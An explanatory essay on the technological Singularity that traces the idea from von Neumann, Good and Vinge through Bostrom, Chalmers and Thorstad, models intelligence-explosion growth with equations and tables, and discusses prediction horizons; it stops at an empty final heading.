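# Predicting the Singularity: the 2020 to 2040 window and the idea of a prediction horizon

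## What do "the Singularity" and "prediction horizon" mean?

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the change it would bring. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word this sense in the 1980s and 1990s. He argued that such intelligence would drive further progress, and that people might be unable to follow where it led.

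Proponents usually add two claims. The first is that a breakthrough in intelligence would bring further breakthroughs, so nobody can forecast far beyond it. The second is that the event will come soon, often at some date between 2020 and 2040. The two claims are independent. A person can think the dates are far too early and still agree that superhuman minds would be hard to predict. Superhuman minds might also arrive one day even if both claims are wrong. Writers use the word "Singularity" for all of these ideas, so they often fail to address one another's arguments.

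### From von Neumann to Vinge

The oldest use of the word that later writers cite is second-hand. In a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. This progress, Ulam wrote, gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. Ulam gave the conversation one sentence in an article of nearly fifty pages, with no date and no sign that the two men had talked about intelligent machines. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a mathematical function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Von Neumann knew the technical sense, but Ulam's report is too brief to show that he intended it.

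In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician at Oxford, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good counted machine design among those activities, so he expected such a machine to build still better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was in favour of it, and his paper opens by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

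Vinge combined the two ideas. By his own account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. In the passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also thought that a novelist setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

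Vinge (1993) gave a fuller statement ten years later in *Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA symposium. He described the Singularity as a point where people must discard their old models, and he listed four ways it might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the first is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense.

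Vinge quoted both of his predecessors in that essay, but he thought von Neumann seemed to be describing normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity, and he thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. The literature is still divided over whether any sufficiently rapid period of change can count as a singularity, as von Neumann's view allows, or whether it requires a superhuman intellect, as Vinge held.

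### A point where a model fails

Many readers take the name to mean that something becomes infinite. This reading has a basis in mathematics. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry explains that a mathematical singularity is a point at which a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. The function 1/*x* does this as *x* approaches zero. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, also traces the name to a function that goes to infinity, in this case the rate of progress.

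Vinge rejected this reading of his term. In 1998, in replies to commentaries on his essay, he wrote that the metaphor referred to a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He said in several of the replies that nothing need become infinite, and conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, made the same point mathematically, describing a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost. The absolute value of *x* is a simple example. Its graph is a V, and the function has no defined slope at the bottom, although its value there is zero. Someone who saw only the left side and extended the line would be wrong about everything on the right.

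The Singularity is also compared to the singularity at the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density. Physicists commonly treat that infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies. The event horizon is the boundary around the black hole from behind which no light reaches an outside observer. The Long Now Foundation, which credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events, cites the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that the ability to predict the future would break down at a singularity. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell had a similar idea that didn't involve black holes or infinity. As Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts, he wrote of "singular points", such as a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible push decides which valley it falls into and prediction becomes impossible.

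Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) that some people dismiss the idea of a technological singularity as unphysical because they wrongly assume it must involve a mathematical one. He found few if any writers who thought infinite progress plausible. An objection to infinite progress therefore doesn't apply to Vinge's version.

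A prediction horizon is the point beyond which an observer's forecasts are no longer useful. Every forecaster has one, with or without superintelligence. A weather service can give useful advice about tomorrow's rain and almost none about rain on a particular day next spring, though it can still predict that the spring will be warmer than the winter. The horizon depends on who is forecasting and what they want to know. Vinge suggested that one event could bring the horizon close for many questions at once, and in 1993 he described science-fiction writers as already facing "an opaque wall across the future". The most extreme version of this idea is strong unknowability, the claim that nothing useful can be known in advance about the world after superintelligence, but a person can believe in a prediction horizon without accepting that claim.

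### Three ways of dividing the idea

Two of the standard ways of separating these claims come from a 1998 exchange that the economist Robin Hanson organised. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, pointed out that "the singularity" could refer to at least three distinct things. The first, Verticality, is the claim that technological development becomes extremely fast at some point. The second, Superintelligence, is the creation of superhuman intelligence. The third, Unpredictability, is the claim that people do not know, and cannot find out, what the world will be like after the singularity.

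A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Bostrom, for example, wrote in a passage that *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes that even if Verticality and Superintelligence were both true, he was not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold. He thought it reasonable to predict, for instance, that a superintelligence would begin to colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Whether or not that forecast is sound, someone can consistently expect a superintelligence and also expect to know something about what it would do.

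In his reply, Vinge treated Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence, not as part of his definition. He limited the definition to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues, and that the resulting progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. The second claim is much weaker than Bostrom's Unpredictability, although Vinge admitted that his intuition still favoured the stronger version.

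Sandberg's division, which the novelist Damien Broderick cited in the same exchange, has different boundaries. In the Transcension, people augment themselves or upload their minds into computers and become something more than human and unknowable. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which events are too strange for people to predict or understand much of them. Vinge said this was part of what he had wanted to convey.

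The remaining version, the Inflexion Point, is unlike anything in Bostrom's list, because it involves a slowdown. Suppose that there is only a finite amount *K* of useful knowledge to discover, and that the amount already known, *X*, grows according to the logistic equation

*X*′ = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*

where *X*′ is the rate of discovery and *r* is a constant. When *X* is small, growth is nearly exponential. The rate reaches its maximum when half of the knowledge is in hand (*X* = *K*/2) and then falls towards zero as discoveries run out. On this version the Singularity is the moment of fastest progress, and everything after it is calmer.

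In the third division, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim of Accelerating Change, the school of Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, while people intuitively expect the future to change at the pace of the recent past. The core claim of the Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge, is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything familiar. The Intelligence Explosion school, that of Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter minds can make themselves smarter still.

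Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims support each other but that their strong forms tend to conflict. Strong Accelerating Change is the claim that progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive. Strong Event Horizon is the claim that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. A writer who extends today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI to the year 2099 accepts strong Accelerating Change but contradicts strong Event Horizon. The writer also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, that progress leaves the old curve as soon as faster minds begin to drive it.

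| What the claim concerns | Bostrom (1998) | Sandberg (by 1998) | Yudkowsky (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of change | Verticality | Inflexion Point | Accelerating Change |
| New kinds of mind | Superintelligence | Transcension | Intelligence Explosion |
| The limits of foresight | Unpredictability | Wall, or Prediction Horizon | Event Horizon |

The rows match only roughly. Bostrom's Superintelligence requires that a superhuman mind exist, while Yudkowsky's Intelligence Explosion also requires that it help to make the next one. The distinction matters because superintelligence could arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg showed this with a simple model in which human ability stays constant and machine ability rises in a straight line. If human ability is 100, and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, they match humans after 45 years and keep improving at the same rate.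 Observers might still report a sudden leap, since people notice differences in ability much more readily near their own level than far below it.

Some definitions exclude this case. *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines the singularity by three components: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Showing that growth will not accelerate would rule out this kind of singularity, but it would not rule out superhuman machines.

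### Human-level AI, superintelligence and takeoff

Human-level AI is a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a person. Surveys and individual forecasters define it differently, which can change a forecast by many years. Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Popular accounts sometimes set a lower standard. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* defines superintelligence as a mind greater than normal human minds in every measurable way, and such a mind could still fall short of the best mathematician or novelist.

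Vinge's phrase "greater-than-human intelligence" doesn't specify how much greater, but he distinguished two forms of it. Weak superhumanity is a mind of human quality that runs very fast. Strong superhumanity is a mind that differs from a human one in quality. He illustrated this difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would ever arrive at a human insight.

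The takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, and a hard one lasts hours to months. Vinge imagined a hard takeoff of perhaps less than 100 hours with no obvious warning, and thought that in a soft one people might still be arguing about when it had begun and ended. He considered a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, but hoped for a soft one.

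These distinctions matter most when someone predicts a date. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, by any of his four routes, came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from projecting growth in information technology, and the discussion forum LessWrong lists it under Accelerating Change. Vinge also reported an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware parity, when a computer matches the estimated processing power of a human brain, was ten to forty years away. Most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted this estimate. Vinge expected self-aware machines to come only after hardware parity, because the software would take many false starts.

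Muehlhauser (2012) distinguished two such events, arguing separately that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. Few people who quote a "Singularity date" make this distinction. Suppose two forecasters both expect human-level AI in 2035 and vastly superhuman AI in 2050. If one dates the Singularity to 2035 and the other to 2050, they will appear to disagree even though they expect the same future.

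## How would one breakthrough in intelligence lead to further ones?

Proponents answer with a feedback loop in which each machine designs a better one, which Good called an intelligence explosion. Good described the idea in one paragraph, and later writers have mostly added premises or tried to quantify it. Such a loop can still achieve little. If each machine improves on its designer by half as much as the designer improved on the machine before it, the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain, however long the loop runs.

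### Good's argument, step by step

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in a step that Good left to the reader. With that step included, the argument has six parts:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a more intelligent machine than people can.
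4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and to each of its successors.
6. If every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

Chalmers supplied step 4. Without it, the argument shows only that the machine would outdo human engineers, which is less than outdoing itself.

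Step 3 assumes that there is room for improvement. A better player doesn't always get a better result. For example, a chess grandmaster and a careful ten-year-old will both draw at noughts and crosses, because the game allows nothing more. Similarly, if human engineers could already build the most intelligent machine possible, a superhuman engineer would only build it sooner. Step 5 has a larger gap, because it leaves out the size of the improvements. The argument is equally valid whether they grow, stay the same size or shrink towards nothing.

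I. J. Good thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, of human thought, or of both. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, later objected that people could not design a system more intelligent than themselves without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of cognition. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answered that engineers might copy a brain by brute force and understand it afterwards, or reach AI through artificial evolution or machine learning, which need not follow the human route.

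### Why the steps might come quickly

Good's argument describes a sequence of machines but gives no dates. The case for speed rests partly on a separate idea, the speed explosion, which Chalmers traced to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that human-level AI systems then take over the engineering. After two years their own speed doubles, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which approaches four years. Yudkowsky gave this argument in a 1996 article, but Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

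An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion can each happen without the other. Machines could become more intelligent slowly, or become faster without having better ideas. Alexander Chislenko, who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, observed that if programmers can model a small insect's intelligence, a million times more speed and memory will give them only a lot of very fast insects. Chalmers thought the two explosions work best together. If each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent, and each takes two years of its own subjective time to design the next, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years.

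The four-year total rests on the unstated assumption that making a new processor consists entirely of thinking. If every cycle also includes six months of factory work that nobody can shorten, the thinking time still shrinks towards zero, but each cycle takes at least six months. The speed of the machines then doubles at most twice a year, which is very fast growth but never reaches infinity.

Vinge's 1993 essay gave another reason to expect rapid progress. In natural selection, a design is tested by whether the animals that have it survive. Vinge pointed out that people can run "what if's" in their heads, and so can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that if machines ran such simulations much faster than brains do, the result would be a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

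In *Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) read this as a claim that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he found that history fits it badly. Progress accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and economic growth barely changed when computers became enormously faster in the twentieth century.

Hal Finney, a regular on the mailing list where the discussion took place, defended Vinge in one of the *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). He suggested that computers had made little difference because the world's total computing power was still small compared with its total brainpower. After a few more decades of growth, computers would supply most of the combined total, and if their problem-solving methods were as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might grow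 a thousandfold or a millionfold. Hanson replied that even on these assumptions the economy might double only every two years or so, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. Doubling every two years would still mean growth of about 41 per cent a year. By this point the two sides agreed that growth could become extraordinary, but they disagreed about whether it would be sudden.

### The premise that carries the argument

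Chalmers wanted anyone who rejects the conclusion to know which premise they are rejecting. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI, before long and absent defeaters.
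2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after and absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after and absent defeaters.

Chalmers concluded that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ (AI far beyond human intelligence) before too long. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on research or a lack of interest. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

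Chalmers called premise 1 the equivalence premise and supported it mainly with the possibility of brain emulation, a simulation of the brain detailed enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. If the brain is a machine and people will one day be able to emulate it, they will be able to create AI. Some philosophers deny that an emulation would be conscious or understand anything. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a system that produces superintelligent outputs would transform the world with or without consciousness or understanding.

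Premise 2, the extension premise, requires only a modest improvement to a method that already works. Chalmers thought engineers could improve most methods of creating AI at least a little, which is enough to get from human level to slightly above it.

Premise 3, the amplification premise, is that slightly superhuman machines would lead to machines as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice. Chalmers based it on a proportionality thesis: within a certain class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, it can produce a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. A hundred such steps would multiply intelligence by almost 14,000.

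His evidence for the thesis was thin. He suggested that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent, citing Alan Turing. Turing seemed to him only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this was a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but less able to design computers, so the example doesn't show that design ability rises with intelligence.

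Thorstad is right about the example, because nobody can learn from one early case whether a relationship will hold for a hundred generations. Chalmers admitted in 2012 that his argument, and the prospects for a full singularity, may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit, as when each improvement is half the size of the last. Chalmers replied that his own argument ruled this out by definition, because it required every step to be at least some fixed size. This keeps the argument logically valid, but someone still has to show that real improvements would not shrink below that size.

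### A model of the loop

An equation makes the dispute easier to follow. Let *I* be the intelligence of the best machine, on a scale where it starts at 1, and suppose that the machine does all the work of improving itself:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* · *I*^*p*

The left side is the rate of improvement. The constant *k* sets the rate at the start, and the exponent *p* determines how the rate changes as the machine becomes more intelligent. A more intelligent machine does more design work, say in proportion to *I*^*a*, but each further improvement may be harder to find, say in proportion to *I*^*b*. Dividing the work by the difficulty gives *p* = *a* − *b*.

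Let *k* be 0.1 a year, so that the machine initially improves at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of *p*.

| Value of *p* | *I* after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | infinite |
| 2 | 2 | infinite | | |

When *p* is 1, the machine improves by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. When *p* is below 1, it keeps improving, but the percentage falls. When *p* is above 1, the percentage rises, and growth is hyperbolic, meaning the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Some writers also fit hyperbolic curves to historical population and economic output.

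The case of *p* = 2 shows where the infinity comes from. According to the equation, the reciprocal 1/*I* falls by exactly 0.1 a year, so it drops from 1 to zero in ten years, at which point *I* has no finite value. For any *p* above 1, *I* becomes infinite after 1/((*p* − 1)*k*) years. If *p* is 1.1, that takes a hundred years.

The table also shows that early data would do little to distinguish the four curves. After five years they all lie between 1.6 and 2, a spread that a slightly different way of measuring intelligence could easily produce. After twenty years, one machine is at 4, another is at 7.4, and the other two are off the scale.

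The proportionality thesis does not settle the value of *p*, because it covers how much each generation improves but not how long the improvement takes. Suppose every machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the first design takes a year. If every design takes a year, intelligence grows exponentially. If each design takes 10 per cent longer than the last, intelligence rises linearly. If design time is inversely proportional to intelligence, infinitely many generations fit into eleven years. The thesis is true in all three cases, so a person could accept everything Chalmers wrote about design ability and still expect a long, gradual rise.

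Chalmers noted that relativity, quantum mechanics and any finite supply of energy rule out infinite intelligence, so a real curve would depart from the equation's and level off at some ceiling. If that ceiling were just above the human level, the explosion would be small even if *p* were 2, while a ceiling a million times higher would leave room for nearly everything proponents describe. Chalmers argued that the space of possible computations is vast, and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to its limits.

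People who reject an intelligence explosion may not be rejecting what Chalmers claimed. If *p* = 1 in the equation, intelligence grows a thousandfold in about 69 years, which is within decades, but the same growth takes about 610 years if *p* = 0.5. Only the sudden event that Vinge and Bostrom thought likely requires hyperbolic growth.

Bostrom argued for such growth in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he modelled a system's rate of improvement as "optimisation power", the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If a machine's optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, *p* is 1. Bostrom also considered a case in which recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, which makes *p* equal to 2. In his worked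 example of this second case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

The assumption that improvement becomes easier as it continues is surprising. Bostrom defended it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If roughly constant effort keeps doubling a system's capacity, each unit of effort must add more capacity than before. Thorstad replied that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant.

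### Do the improvements get harder?

The argument that improvements in intelligence get harder to find goes back at least to Hanson's comment in the 1998 exchange *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson imagined an engineer who makes himself 1 per cent smarter, then does it again a little faster, and so on. The engineer would reach infinite intelligence in a finite time, but only if each 1 per cent were as hard to find as the one before. Hanson thought a sensible engineer would make the easiest improvements first. Similarly, schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each further year of study eventually adds less to productivity, and factory workers improve quickly at first and then slowly.

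He also gave larger examples. Average IQ scores rose steadily throughout the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but the rise did not accelerate. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems also became harder.

In a message that Hanson quoted on the mailing list, Yudkowsky objected that none of these examples contains a loop. The Flynn effect improves brains, but it doesn't improve the process that produces brains. Moore's law improves chips and some of the tools for designing them, but the engineers think with the same brains as before. An intelligence that stays roughly constant will run out of easy improvements. But if the intelligence rises, Yudkowsky argued, the list of improvements changes at every step, because a smarter mind can think of improvements that the previous one could not.

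This answer explains why Hanson's examples can't refute the loop, but it gives no reason to think the loop is strong. New ideas could appear on the list more slowly than the machine uses up the old ones. Yudkowsky later treated this as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He called it "an open problem" in his paper on the subject.

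Thorstad had better data on how research becomes harder. He compared it to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the fish near the surface first and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. In semiconductors, the productivity of research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent enough to make up the difference.

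Thorstad accepted that AI systems doing research would ease the problem a little, because part of it comes from human limits. Young scientists have more to learn every decade before they reach the frontier, and a machine could hold all of that knowledge at once. But he argued that there are also fewer discoveries left to make, which would still be true if the researchers were more capable.

The semiconductor figures are also consistent with an intelligence explosion, though. At one doubling every two years, the period from 1971 to 2014 contains about 21 doublings, so an eighteenfold rise in research effort means that each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If the chips themselves did the research, and a chip with twice as many transistors did twice as much of it, each doubling would provide 100 per cent more research effort while making the next doubling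 14 per cent harder. Diminishing returns would then be far too weak to stop the explosion, and if the first doubling took two years, the whole infinite series would take less than five.

The conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that doubling the number of transistors would double research output. The loop accelerates if doubling the hardware raises research output by more than 14 per cent, and slows down if the increase is smaller. Thorstad doubts that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he thinks it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling rose linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

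Vinge had imagined a law of this kind in 1998, when he asked what could explain a world with no Singularity by 2050. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. He didn't claim that it was true, and admitted that he had given no way to measure effectiveness. But in a list of outcomes he posted that September, he ranked the failure to manage complex software as the second most likely, after a very hard takeoff.

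On a crude reading of this law, the loop would fail. It takes about 37 doublings to get from one transistor to a chip with 114 billion, so one more doubling raises the logarithm of the transistor count by less than 3 per cent, well short of the 14 per cent that the loop needs.

Straight-line performance is weaker evidence for the law than it seems, because the choice of scale can make a line straight. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither the rating nor the odds measure how much research the program could do. Changing the scale of intelligence can turn an exponential curve into a straight line, but it can't remove a date at which the underlying growth becomes unbounded.

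A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody that tests the argument. A superteacher is a teacher whom existing teachers have trained to surpass them all. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and the result would be a "teaching explosion". Teachers have trained teachers for thousands of years without one, so something must be wrong with the parody. Chalmers suggested that ordinary training may never produce a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. The last of these limits might not apply to AI design, because engineers can enlarge a computer but teachers can't enlarge a pupil's brain. The proportionality thesis was supposed to settle whether the other two apply.

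### Experiments, factories and money

A machine that easily finds improvements might still have to wait for the rest of the world. Max More, a philosopher who also took part in the 1998 discussion, expected human-level AI but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly, and predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, but cognitive scientists have not yet worked out how to make anyone smarter. Very fast machines of human quality would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Even a superintelligence would need money, physical equipment and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their usual pace. More noted that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough for any gain in productivity to show.

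In his reply, Vinge did not answer these points individually but referred More to the argument about faster simulation. Hanson complained that this answered nothing, and it does leave More's main objection unanswered. A simulation can replace an experiment only when someone already knows the relevant laws well enough to write the simulation. A machine can play a billion games of chess against itself because it has the complete rules, but nobody has complete rules for how a new drug acts in the human body.

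Chalmers gave a stronger reply, though he was answering McDermott. He argued that even if machines could never have better algorithms than people, speed and numbers might make up the difference. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of the best scientists on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and thought it would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. This answers More's remark about cognitive scientists, since a few thousand researchers working for a few decades may have been too small an effort. The argument is weaker where progress depends on experiments. The Manhattan Project needed enriched uranium and plutonium as well as ideas, and the plants that made them took years to build and run.

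Thorstad illustrated the problem of delays with a calculation, following work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If a process has ten parts of equal length and a machine makes nine of them instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster, because the tenth part still takes as long as before, however intelligent the machine is. Self-improving AI would need energy, minerals, capital equipment and factories, and Thorstad thought it implausible that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. The hardware also has physical limits, as the smallest transistors he described were only about ten times as wide as an atom. A new semiconductor plant cost billions of dollars.

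These limits slow some ways of improving a machine more than others. A better program can run on existing computers within minutes, whereas a better chip needs a factory, and more chips need more factories and power stations. A loop of software improvements alone therefore avoids the slowest steps, at least until it has exhausted most of the gains possible on existing hardware. Even this loop may need large experiments, because researchers often can't tell whether a change to an AI system works until they have trained and tested the system, which takes computing power and time.

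These objections don't refute Chalmers's argument, because he counted shortages of resources among the defeaters. If a lack of chips, energy or experimental equipment stopped the loop, his conclusion about what would happen "absent defeaters" would still be true, but it would be of little use to anyone trying to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

### Measuring the loop

In 1998 Vinge named several signs that would show whether the world was heading for a Singularity. One was a change in how people build large systems. If programmers continued to specify every step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint, but if they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology, he would bet on the Singularity. This sign has appeared in today's large AI models, which developers build by training neural networks on data, without writing out the rules that produce the answers. But the sign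 concerns only the method, and a method that has worked well so far could still run into diminishing returns.

Another of his signs, more directly related to the loop, was that the most effective research organisations would no longer suffer from a shortage of scientists and engineers, because machines would be doing their work. An AI developer can look for this by measuring the share of its own research that its systems do. Outsiders can rarely check this figure, and the developer chooses what to include. Even an accurate figure would not show how fast the research is going. If machines do half of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the research goes twice as fast. If machines do 90 per cent, it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes as machines take over the last few tasks, and a developer could report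 a high share for years while its research went only a few times faster.

Estimating *p* requires knowing how much faster each generation of AI improves the next when everything else stays the same, but in practice other things change too. A company whose systems are improving twice as fast as before may also have hired more researchers and bought many more computers, just as chip makers kept Moore's law going by spending more each year. The speed-up might then come mostly or entirely from the extra spending rather than from the loop.

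## Why would superintelligence limit prediction, and how much could still be foreseen?

Vinge and the people who took up his idea gave three reasons why forecasts would stop being useful once superhuman minds exist. Change might become so fast that forecasts go out of date almost at once. The new minds might have thoughts that people cannot follow, as goldfish cannot follow ours. Or predicting what a smarter agent will do might take a forecaster who is just as smart as that agent. A person can accept one of these reasons without accepting the others.

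### When change outruns the forecast

Fast growth shortens the time a forecast stays useful, but it doesn't by itself create a point beyond which prediction is impossible. Suppose a forecaster predicts a growing quantity, such as the world's total computing power, and can tolerate being wrong by a factor of ten. The true growth rate turns out to be 20 per cent higher than she assumed. If she expected growth of 3 per cent a year, her forecast stays useful for about 380 years. If she expected the quantity to double every two years, the forecast lasts 33 years, and if she expected it to double every month, 1.4 years.

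All three figures come from the same calculation. When the assumed growth rate is off by a fifth, the prediction is off by a factor equal to the fifth root of the predicted growth. That factor reaches ten when the predicted growth is 100,000-fold. This takes about 17 doublings, however long each one lasts, so the horizon gets shorter in years as growth speeds up.

Under hyperbolic growth, however, tolerating a larger error barely extends the useful forecast. Suppose the forecaster expects a self-improving machine to follow the curve with *p* = 2, which reaches infinity after ten years, and the true rate is again 20 per cent higher. The real curve reaches infinity after eight years and four months. Her forecast is already ten times too low less than two months before that date, so accepting a much larger error would extend its useful life by less than two months.

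| Growth that the forecaster expects | Horizon if a tenfold error is tolerable | Horizon if a thousandfold error is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent a year | 380 years | 1,150 years |
| Doubling every two years | 33 years | 100 years |
| Doubling every month | 1.4 years | 4.2 years |
| Hyperbolic, infinite after ten years | 8.2 years | 8.3 years |

Only the last row contains anything like a point beyond which the forecaster can't predict. Real growth would level off before it reached infinity, so the world would continue past that point, but she couldn't use her equation to predict what it would be like.

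A break in a trend can have a similar effect. If a quantity that has always doubled every two years starts to double every month, anyone still using the old rate will be wrong by a factor of ten within about three and a half months. The error comes mainly from not knowing about the break, since someone who knew its date and the new rate could go on forecasting for another year or more.

In 1998 Hanson similarly thought the radical part of Vinge's claim was that superhuman machines would appear within a few decades, and a world we would find very difficult to picture within a few years of that. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might create both if they kept improving their technology for a billion years. If Hanson is right, this version of the horizon depends on whether progress would become so fast, which both he and More doubted.

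The calculation also assumes that the forecaster has picked a quantity that matters. Chislenko pointed out that enthusiasts had first plotted population, then energy consumption, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. In 2050, a forecaster might find that she had predicted the number of computers correctly but missed nearly everything people wanted to know about the period.

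### Goldfish and butterflies

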